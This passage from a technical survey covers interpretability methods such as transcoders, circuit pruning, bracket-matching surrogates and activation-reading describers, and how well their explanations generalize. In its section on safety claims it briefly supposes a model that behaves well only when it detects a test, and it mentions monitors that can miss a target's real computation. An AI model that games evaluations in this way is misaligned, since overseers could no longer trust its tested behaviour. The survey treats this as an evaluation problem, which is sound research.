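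They then looked for the features responsible. Some transcoder features are near-copies of single MLP neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. At one layer, these "neuron features" alone reached the full transcoder's 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

The other features also depended more on the training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer from different random starting points and counted the features that appeared in both. The two transcoders shared about 9,800 features when each had 32,000, but only about 22,000, or 2%, when each had a million, and those accounted for only 13.7% of feature activations. Because both transcoders were trained on the same layer, these differences came from the surrogate, as they do when surrogate trees change from sample to sample. In one of the two training methods, many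 features that did not copy neurons also stayed close to their random starting directions.

These results don't show that transcoders memorize particular passages. A low Jacobian similarity could partly reflect superposition, and some features that don't copy neurons may describe real concepts that the network spreads over several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase, while single neurons almost never were. The researchers are unsure how far the original network represents such phrases. Common phrases are repeated inputs, and a feature for one can make the transcoder sparser, so some of these features may exist only in the transcoder.

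There is also some evidence in favour of transcoders from *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which tests them on a network whose true features are known. The output directions they learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders, an older method that reconstructs a layer's activations from those same activations. Predicting a layer's output from its input apparently makes invented features less likely, though 0.709 is still well short of full recovery.

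### Skipping a step

A cross-layer transcoder can fail in another way, by turning a calculation with several steps into a lookup table. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes

$$(a\;\text{XOR}\;b)\;\text{AND}\;(c\;\text{XOR}\;d)$$

where each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

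$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a=1$ and $b=-1$, then $e=1$ and $f=0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both neurons are zero. The second layer has one neuron:

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

It outputs 1 only if both XORs are true, which happens for four of the 16 possible inputs.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. Only eight of its features were ever active, all in the first layer. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four each responded to a case in which one XOR is false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate results.

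The network's second neuron computes the answer from the first layer's results, and the network can't produce an answer without it. Someone reading this transcoder would conclude instead that the network goes straight from the inputs to the answer. An ordinary transcoder, which can write only to its own layer, also matched every output, but it learned a second-layer feature that reads $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

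No held-out test on this domain could detect the error, because the transcoder is right on all 16 possible inputs. An intervention exposes the difference. Take $a=b=1$, $c=1$ and $d=-1$, so that only the second XOR is true and the answer is 0. Forcing $e$ to 1 gives the network's second neuron an input of $1+1-1$, so it outputs 1. The transcoder computed its answer from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ before the change, so it still outputs 0 as long as its second-layer features remain inactive.

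### Why the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little added penalty, because the penalty depends on the length of its concatenated output vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt N$, whereas $N$ separate features, each writing to one layer, have a total length of $N$. For ten layers, the lengths are about 3.2 and 10. The tanh in Anthropic's loss reduces the added penalty further because it levels off.

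Cross-layer transcoders are partly meant to let one feature stand for several layers in a row that strengthen the same concept. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven successive Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder represented them all with features in layer 1. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature and the two reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer transcoder couldn't show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this interaction also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

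One proposed remedy is to penalise the length of each output vector separately, so that writing to ten layers incurs ten times the penalty of writing to one. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to the distribution of active features across layers. Another proposed remedy is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but not short ones.

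### Signs of shortcuts in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If the penalty favours shortcuts, early layers should account for too much of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained jointly on the same model had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance probably didn't come from GPT-2.

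The same pattern appeared in explanations of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Researchers traced the model's top prediction on several dozen prompts back through both kinds of transcoder. With ordinary transcoders, every layer contributed a similar amount, but with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

The choice of transcoder can also change the explanation of a prediction. Gemma 2 has memorized the MIT licence, a common software licence, and predicts "sell" after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the ordinary transcoders, two groups of features produced this prediction. One promoted forms of "sell", and the other promoted present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Suppressing the second group made the original model predict "selling". The same features were active on an invented licence and had a similar effect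 there, so they weren't specific to the memorized text.

The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features. Its "sell" features connected mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular words. A researcher using it would conclude that Gemma 2 reproduces the licence from a lookup table, whereas one using the ordinary transcoders would conclude that the model relies heavily on general grammar.

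The steering result favours the second account, since changing the verb features altered the original network's prediction. It doesn't prove that the network relies on those features in the way the graph implies. Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma 2. The model may in fact look up the licence, in which case the ordinary transcoders would be wrong to include extra steps. The comparison also used two existing transcoders that differed in more than their architecture. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide some independent support, though they too call their finding preliminary. In two cross-layer transcoders, the features that relied most on writing to later layers resembled the network's own neurons least.

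Some readers found the Boolean example unconvincing because the two models always give the same output. One suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1, where a lookup table would probably give different answers, and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. That standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict behaviour, but someone checking whether a model carries out its intermediate calculations needs more than correct predictions.

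### Circuits cut out of the network itself

An explanation that uses only parts of the original network avoids invented features, but it can still overfit, because training determines which parts to keep. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, then pruned them for one narrow task at a time, keeping only the units needed to perform it. They offered the small circuit that remained as an explanation of how the model does the task.

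A replication found that the circuits were usually small and looked interpretable, as Gao and colleagues had reported. To test whether pruning would find a circuit for a task the model couldn't do, the researcher took prompts that should continue with "he" or "she" and changed the required answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 units that gave these absurd answers more than 95% of the time. The real task took about ten units to reach a similar loss. Pruning had built a mechanism out of whatever parts were available, as with maps that steer a random network.

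A second test showed that the pruned circuits can rely on a shortcut. In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right continuation is "him", because the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people in the fit set always had different genders, so a circuit could find the pronoun from the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, and many of those circuits had learned only the shortcut. More held-out prompts with one man and one woman would not have revealed this, but when both people had the same gender, these circuits failed completely, while the original model was right on 81% of such prompts.

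Even a circuit that gets the right answers can misrepresent how the original model works. On a simpler pronoun task, the original model's attention focused on the person's name, but the pruned circuit attended equally to every word and relied on units that happened to respond only to names. These results count against the pruning method, but they don't show that training models with few weights is a mistake.

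### Clean inputs and inputs that carry errors

In a replacement model, each substitute has to work with the output of the substitutes before it, which offers another way to test whether it has learned its layer's function or merely fits its training conditions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLPs in a small language model. They gave each substitute either clean inputs, which are what the original MLP would have received, or error-carrying inputs, which are the residual stream as altered by the earlier substitutes. In a third arrangement, they replaced only one MLP at a time.

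They trained separate transcoders for each arrangement, all with the aim of matching the model's final predictions. The figures are increases in the model's loss when predicting the next token, so lower is better:

| Training | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-carrying inputs) |
| Error-carrying inputs | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean inputs) |
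| One MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four replaced) |

An increase of 3 means the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 20. If each transcoder had learned exactly what its MLP computes, all three arrangements would give similar results. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on inputs containing earlier transcoders' errors had partly learned to compensate for those particular errors.

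Such a transcoder has overfit to the other substitutes, though it may not have memorized any text. Testing it on new text would not reveal this overfitting as long as the same substitutes surrounded it. Anthropic's 50% result came from a harder test, because Ameisen and colleagues trained their cross-layer transcoder only on clean inputs, while the full replacement model passed its errors from layer to layer. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic trained its transcoders to reproduce each layer's output, not the final predictions.

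Bushnaq and colleagues propose dividing up the network's own weights instead of training new layers. Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}$$

For each token, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs. Training then weakens or removes the others, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that does the most damage, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. This should discourage pieces that serve only one repeated passage, because on other text they would be marked as unnecessary but sometimes only weakened, and would then change the predictions.

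Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of pieces available to the method from half to four times the usual number. The method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces throughout, whereas the number of features that transcoders used rose roughly in line with the number available. Bushnaq and colleagues note that, in the extreme, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every example in its fit set.

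VPD's increase in loss was also stable, at 0.32 to 0.42 in all three arrangements. The best transcoders did better when tested as trained, as one would expect if they had adapted to those conditions. However, VPD failed when the search for damaging combinations ran for much longer than in the milder tests. Two VPD runs from different random starting points were less alike than two ordinary transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output. The model had only four layers and 67 million parameters, so it isn't clear how the method would work on a large one.

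Training can also make transcoders less dependent on one another. Hu and colleagues trained transcoders to imitate only the difference between a model's MLPs before and after it learned to reason at length. Their "bridging loss" passes activations from the replacement model into the remaining layers of the original, and vice versa, and penalises any change in the final prediction. The model's 28 layers allow about 268 million combinations of original and replaced layers, so the loss covers only those that switch between the models once.

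With all the transcoders, the replacement predicted a different next token from the reasoning model on 9.2% to 13.6% of tokens, compared with 28.5% when the old MLPs had no transcoders. Replacing only some of the layers always changed the predictions less than replacing all of them, which suggests that later transcoders weren't correcting the errors of earlier ones. Without the bridging loss, the transcoders still reproduced the model's activations closely, but its predictions changed much more when only some layers were replaced. Mixing layers detects transcoders that depend on each other's errors, but it can miss a datapoint feature, because a transcoder that has memorized a repeated passage gives the right output on that passage whichever layers surround it.

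## Does agreement on familiar inputs carry over to unfamiliar ones?

A held-out test normally uses new inputs of the same kind as the fit set, but people often apply an explanation to inputs of a new kind, such as applicants at a bank's new branch abroad. Write $P$ for the population that supplied the fit set and $Q$ for the new one. The surrogate's extra disagreement on $Q$ has two parts:

$$L_Q(g)-L_{\text{fit}}(g)=\big[L_P(g)-L_{\text{fit}}(g)\big]+\big[L_Q(g)-L_P(g)\big]$$

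The first bracket is the fidelity gap, which memorization widens. The second is the effect of distribution shift, and no number of held-out inputs from $P$ can measure it.

An analyst can sometimes at least put an upper bound on the disagreement rate under $Q$. If no type of input is more than $w$ times as common in $Q$ as in $P$, then $L_Q(g)\le w\,L_P(g)$. The tree in the earlier audit disagreed with its network on 9.5% of held-out applicants, so it would disagree on at most 19% at a branch where no type of applicant is more than twice as common as in $P$. But the bound doesn't cover applicants of a type that never occurs in $P$.

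### A network that matches brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested surrogates on inputs unlike those in the fit set. They trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets of 20 types. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so after "( [ { }" the only closing bracket allowed is "]". The nesting depth is the number of brackets still open, which is two in this example. The training sequences were nested at most 10 deep.

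Two sequences have the same structure if they open and close brackets at the same positions, as "()[]" and "{}()" do. Friedman and colleagues scored the networks on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their partners:

| Test set | How it differs from the training sequences | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Familiar structures with different bracket types | 100% |
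| Unseen structures | New structures, depth up to 10 | almost 100% |
| Greater depth | Nesting beyond the training limit, up to 20 | about 75% |

Each network had two layers with one attention head apiece. The first layer appeared to work out the depth at each position, and the second used it to find the bracket that needed closing. In the second layer, each position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, each position $j$ up to $i$ has a key vector $k_j$, and the share of attention that $i$ gives to $j$ is

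$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_l}}$$

The surrogates were copies of the network in which Friedman and colleagues simplified only this step, in one of three ways:

- **Projection.** They collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, found the few directions that account for most of their variation (the leading singular vectors), and discarded everything outside those directions.
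- **Clustering.** They sorted the same keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. This requires no data, so it can't overfit.

With four of the original 32 dimensions, the projected model matched the network's predictions on nearly 100% of seen structures. On unseen structures, the network was still almost always right, but the projected model often disagreed with it. Clustering gave a similar gap.

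When a simplified model attended to the wrong bracket, it was generally an even number of positions away from the right one. The simplified keys and queries still encoded whether a depth was odd or even, but they encoded the exact depth imprecisely. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even is enough to identify it in a sequence with two levels, but leaves five possibilities in a sequence with ten.

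This failure also occurs on inputs from the training distribution. There are about 9.7 million ways to arrange 15 pairs of brackets, even before choosing their types, so a random sample from that distribution consists almost entirely of unseen structures. Friedman and colleagues tested such a sample and got nearly identical results to those on long sequences with unseen structures. A random held-out set would therefore have exposed the problem. It didn't show up in the seen-structure test because the sequences there were unusually short and repeated familiar patterns. The projected model probably also did badly on much of its own fit set, since four directions can't store individual sequences, which would make this a case of underfitting.

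### Surrogates that understate and overstate

The training distribution never produces sequences with greater nesting depth, so they are a new kind of input. Friedman and colleagues used them to compare the network with a projection onto eight dimensions. At shallower depths both made similar mistakes, often attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. At depths 11 and 12 the network usually succeeded but the projected model did poorly, so someone relying on the projected model would underestimate how well the network generalizes.

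One-hot attention differed from the network in the other direction. It matched the network closely on every other test set, but was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper sequences. The network often gives the right bracket in these sequences the most attention but spreads too much of the rest over other brackets. Suppose the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and three brackets of another type get 20% each. The network may predict the other type, which has 60% in total, while the one-hot model ignores those three brackets and gets the answer right.

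In both cases, the simplification removed something that made little difference on familiar inputs. The surrogate will understate how well the target generalizes if the missing part helps the target on new inputs, and overstate it if the missing part hurts. Agreement on familiar inputs can't show which will happen. Comparing the two models' average accuracy on new inputs can also mislead, because a surrogate that is more accurate than the target on some inputs and less accurate on others may have the same average.

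One remedy is to fit the surrogate to more varied inputs. Friedman and colleagues expect that including deeper sequences would improve the clusters. This may not be enough for projection, because projection keeps the directions that vary most, which may not be the ones that most affect the model's output. A direction that accounts for 1% of the variation could determine the answer at depth 12.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

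The same researchers trained larger networks, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in Java functions. They then projected the keys and queries of one head at a time and measured agreement on characters that the original network predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

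More deeply nested Java, however, produced no detectable gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text also helps predict the next bracket, so blurring one head's attention does less harm.

The gap was larger when the network was predicting closing brackets and names that had already appeared in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which a network can often predict from the preceding few characters. One head stood out because reducing it from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. It appears to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. An analyst who reported agreement on repeated names separately would have noticed a problem from the Java results alone, but not how much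 worse it would be in the other languages.

A third task was to translate simple instructions, such as "turn thrice", into commands. The surrogates matched the original as well on new combinations with the verb "jump" as on familiar instructions, but slightly less well on sequences longer than those in training. A change in the inputs that looks large to a person therefore doesn't always reduce agreement.

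All these networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Explanations of real models often simplify many components at once, so the errors from each simplification could compound.

### Tests on larger models

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how explanations transfer in GPT-2 small and in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their surrogates were circuits, which keep only the 5% of a model's internal connections that seem most important for a task. They scored each circuit $C$ by how much of the full model's performance it recovers:

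$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how much a model favours the right answer over a chosen wrong one, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection disrupted. A circuit that performs as well as the full model scores 1. Rai and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it is a kind of fidelity because it compares outputs.

They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant. They then tested each circuit on 200 held-out prompts from the same variant and on prompts from related ones. Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in seven neither did. One task asks what a box contains after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found from questions about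 the first item scored 0.93 on new questions about the first item but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

That circuit may still be right about the first item. The model may use a different mechanism for the eighth, and the mistake would then be to present the circuit as explaining the whole task. Transfer was better on other tasks, and all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence worked in both directions.

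Rai and colleagues also found a drawback to using more varied inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all its connections came from the two separate circuits, with 15% only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. The mixed circuit predicts well on both tasks, but it would be wrong to interpret it as a single mechanism.

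Another approach is to find the circuit again on the new kind of input and compare it with the original. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers, dividing the number of components the two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Its method leaves out components that are sensitive to changes in the data, and generally found more similar circuits across datasets than standard methods did. The exception was a set of images chosen to be unlike any known category, where results varied widely for both its method and the standard ones.

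### Noticing when inputs are unfamiliar

If analysts can't guarantee that a surrogate works on new inputs, they may at least be able to detect when it is outside its range. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, do this with sparse autoencoders. For an activation vector $h$ that the autoencoder reconstructs as $\hat h$, their warning score is

$$F(h)=\frac{\|h-\hat h\|^2}{s}+\sum_i a_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

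where $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the fit set, $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is how often that feature was active in the fit set. The score rises if the reconstruction is poor or if rare features are active. With natural logarithms, a feature that was active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one that was active half the time has a weight of zero.

In a small language model trained on stories without typos, putting a typo in every word increased the number of active autoencoder features by nearly 30%. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the language model infers spurious concepts from the typos. But the autoencoder wasn't trained on typos either, so some of the extra features may appear because it describes unfamiliar activations poorly. Typos do affect language models themselves. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a broad knowledge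 test fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. A rise in active features can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs, whichever model causes it, but it is weak evidence about which concepts the language model is representing.

The choice of fit set also matters for sparse autoencoders on ordinary text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained only on medical text explained 15–20% more of the variance in activations on medical text than general-purpose ones did. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes built on sparse autoencoder features often transferred to altered prompts less well than ordinary linear probes.

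### Does the mechanism help to predict new behaviour?

One of the main reasons to interpret a model is to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, though *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures to generalize as a significant challenge still. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that knowing the mechanism can help. They tried to predict when Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, using methods developed only on familiar prompts.

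Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier research had found in the model. One such algorithm decides whether a price lies between two bounds by comparing it with each. For a new prompt, the method takes the activations that should hold the result of a comparison and copies them into the model's runs on several familiar prompts that it answers correctly. If the model's answers change as the algorithm implies, the method predicts that the model will get the new prompt right.

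The table gives each method's AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones:

| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency format | Names, familiar | Names, another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Probe on the algorithm's variable | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
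| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

On familiar prices, the two probes beat counterfactual simulation, but both did much worse when the currency format changed. The second probe did worse even though it read the right variable, probably because it had still learned from familiar prompts what a correct answer looks like. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten tests with altered prompts, but it depends on knowing the algorithm. The researchers knew little about the mechanism the model used on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on familiar questions from that exam, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the model's own confidence.

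Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that a prediction about a model's behavior can succeed even when the proposed mechanism is wrong. They trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of a single type of bracket. Each training sequence either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, or did neither, so a network could learn to count brackets or to check nesting. The two rules give different answers for ")(", which has equal counts but wrong nesting.

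All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar sequences, but they followed different rules on sequences like ")(". Some used neither rule and only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one, although they could not have been doing this on familiar sequences. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Networks whose heads did this on familiar sequences usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones.

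To test the natural explanation, that these heads check the nesting, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly. For one type of head, this made networks worse at following the nesting rule, as expected. For the other, more common type, it made them better, so those heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. Finding this correlation required hundreds of networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs was already known, and nobody has such a collection for a frontier model.

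### Is faithfulness just agreement on all inputs?

Some readers of the Boolean transcoder example objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Li and colleagues take a similar position and compare it with instrumentalism in the philosophy of science, which holds that theories are tools for predicting observations. Scientific realists hold that theories should also describe what is really there.

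Two procedures can agree on every input and still compute their answers differently. One program might multiply 23 by 47 by adding up 47 copies of 23, while another looks up single-digit products in a table and combines them. If both programs are correct, they will give the same answer to every multiplication problem, but an explanation that says the first program uses a table is still false.

This can also happen in trained networks. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer transformers on the same kind of bracket sequences that Friedman and colleagues used. They proved that a network can predict these sequences optimally at any length while spreading its attention evenly over all brackets, instead of concentrating it on the bracket that needs closing. This works if the effects of each matched pair cancel out, because a closed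 pair no longer matters for what follows. The networks they trained in the ordinary way were at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns differed greatly from one another, and most did not pick out the bracket to close.

Shabalin and Piotrowski set a stricter standard for replacement models: changing something inside the replacement should have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the original. Write $f_u(x)$ for the target's output on input $x$ after an internal change $u$, and $g_{u'}(x)$ for the surrogate's output after the matching change $u'$. The stricter standard is then

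$$f_u(x)=g_{u'}(x)\ \text{ for every } x \text{ and } u$$

The two multiplication programs are functionally equivalent but don't meet this standard, because deleting the table of products breaks only one of them.

The disagreement matters less in practice than in principle, because nobody can test a language model on every input. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose testing explanations on inputs where the proposed mechanism should still work but likely shortcuts should fail. Someone who cares only about prediction can accept this test, and so can someone who wants the true mechanism. Passing it makes the proposed mechanism more credible, though another mechanism might pass too.

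### Which safety claims need more than agreement?

To support a claim about a model's behaviour, a surrogate only has to agree with the model on the relevant inputs. If a developer says that a model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili as reliably as in English, it doesn't matter how the model recognizes them. A surrogate that correctly predicts the refusals in both languages is enough, and an evaluator who can query the model can test it directly in Swahili.

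A claim about how a model reaches its answers needs more evidence than matching outputs. Suppose a developer says that a model performs the calculations in its written reasoning, instead of recalling the answer and writing plausible steps around it. A surrogate could reproduce every word of the reasoning and every answer without showing whether the model calculates or recalls.

Claims about modifying or monitoring the target's internal workings also need the stricter standard. If the surrogate uses a component to plan a cyberattack but the target doesn't, removing that component from the target won't remove the ability. Likewise, an alarm on the target that reads an intermediate result won't work if only the surrogate computes that result.

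A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is a harder case. It behaves differently from a reliably safe model on some inputs, so comparing the two on *all* inputs would in principle tell them apart. But evaluators may be unable to write a test that the model mistakes for real use, and they may then have to rely solely on evidence about its mechanism.

Experiments on the mechanism must also cover unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues forced their networks' attention to be even, accuracy on familiar sequences fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on unfamiliar ones often changed substantially. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. So a developer who removes a component and sees no harm on familiar prompts can't assume that the model will behave the same way on unfamiliar ones.

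## Do models trained to describe activations report the target's state or their own knowledge?

A probe answers one question, which its designer has to choose in advance. To ask open-ended questions, researchers feed the target's activations to a second language model and have it answer in words. This describer is usually a copy of the target, so it starts with the same knowledge of the world and can give a correct answer that did not come from the activations.

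### Three ways to turn activations into words

If the describer is a copy of the target, the target's activations have the same number of dimensions as the describer's token vectors, so researchers can insert an activation into the describer's prompt where a token's vector would normally go.

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, only combine the activation with a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and let the describer continue. Both rely on the assumption that a copy of the target can already interpret the target's activations, so neither has a training objective.

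Another method trains the describer on questions with known answers. For example, researchers instruct the target to speak formally, save its activations during a conversation, and train the describer to answer "formal and professional" to a question about the assistant's tone. If $q$ is the question, $A$ the activations and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the tokens of the correct answer, training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{QA}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid q,A,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

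Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such describers on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the target's instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. The rest asked for up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations. The oracle adds each activation $v$ to the vector $e$ at a placeholder in its prompt, after scaling $v$ to the same length:

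$$e'=e+\|e\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

This training requires researchers to know the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that requirement by training two copies of the target together. The verbalizer, $V$, writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and the reconstructor, $R$, has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

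$$\mathcal L_{\text{NLA}}=\mathbb E_{h}\,\mathbb E_{z\sim V(h)}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. This loss doesn't require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on text summaries written by Claude and penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. On three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

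### How a describer can be right without reading the answer

Suppose the target processes the phrase "the United States" and a researcher asks the describer for the country's currency. The describer may recover "United States" from the activation and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge, whether or not the target represented the dollar. Testing the describer on held-out countries won't expose this, because it has learned their currencies too.

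Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from querying the model. They tested whether earlier benchmarks require any. Their baseline was the describer's original language model, which received the input text and the question but no activations. If a benchmark required privileged information, this baseline should have done badly. These are the shares of correct answers when Llama 3.1 8B was both target and describer:

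| Fact requested | Describer trained on questions | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

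With another model, Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. The trained describer did beat the baseline on Llama's two athlete tasks, perhaps because it was trained to give short answers and only the first 20 tokens of each answer counted.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a describer could plausibly work by recovering the input. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from one layer's activations, and gave its reconstructions to an ordinary Llama, whose average over the six tasks was again 0.64. A high score on these tasks may therefore show only that the activations preserve the input, though this result doesn't prove that describers reconstruct the text first.

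An unrelated describer, which might avoid the problem of shared knowledge, performed badly. When Ministral was trained to describe Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the same six tasks.

### When the target knows something the describer doesn't

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They trained the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but left the describer unchanged. In one version of the data, each person's attributes fit what their name might suggest. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used invented attributes.

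The describer trained on questions named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. In the third version, it and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes, although separate tests confirmed that the target had learned them. With the shuffled data, the describer was apparently guessing from the names, because its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

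Li and colleagues next taught the describer facts about 200 invented people. Its accuracy across the six attributes averaged 24% when the target had learned the same facts and 27% when the target had learned none of them, so it did just as well when the activations could not contain the answer. Some of the correct answers in the second case were probably luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a describer that reported only what the target had learned would have scored zero there.

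The earlier zeros are harder to interpret, because a model can store a fact that doesn't appear in the activations a researcher saves. Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of the test with shuffled attributes and an oracle that had never seen activations from the retrained target. On open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained describer to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. Broader training therefore seems to let a describer read some facts outside its own knowledge, though it still misses most of them.

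### What a benchmark needs

A benchmark that distinguishes reading the target's activations from guessing needs facts that the target has learned, the describer hasn't, and the input doesn't reveal. It also needs facts that only the describer has learned, because a correct answer about those shows that the describer is using its own knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest questions that the two models answer differently. If the target's activations move the describer towards the target's answer, that is evidence that the describer is reading them.

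The describer should also outperform a model given only the text, and do better with activations than without them. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tried an oracle on Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics. The oracle was a retrained Qwen model, so it already contained the censored facts, and it gave them more readily without activations than with them. Its training had apparently weakened its tendency to withhold them.

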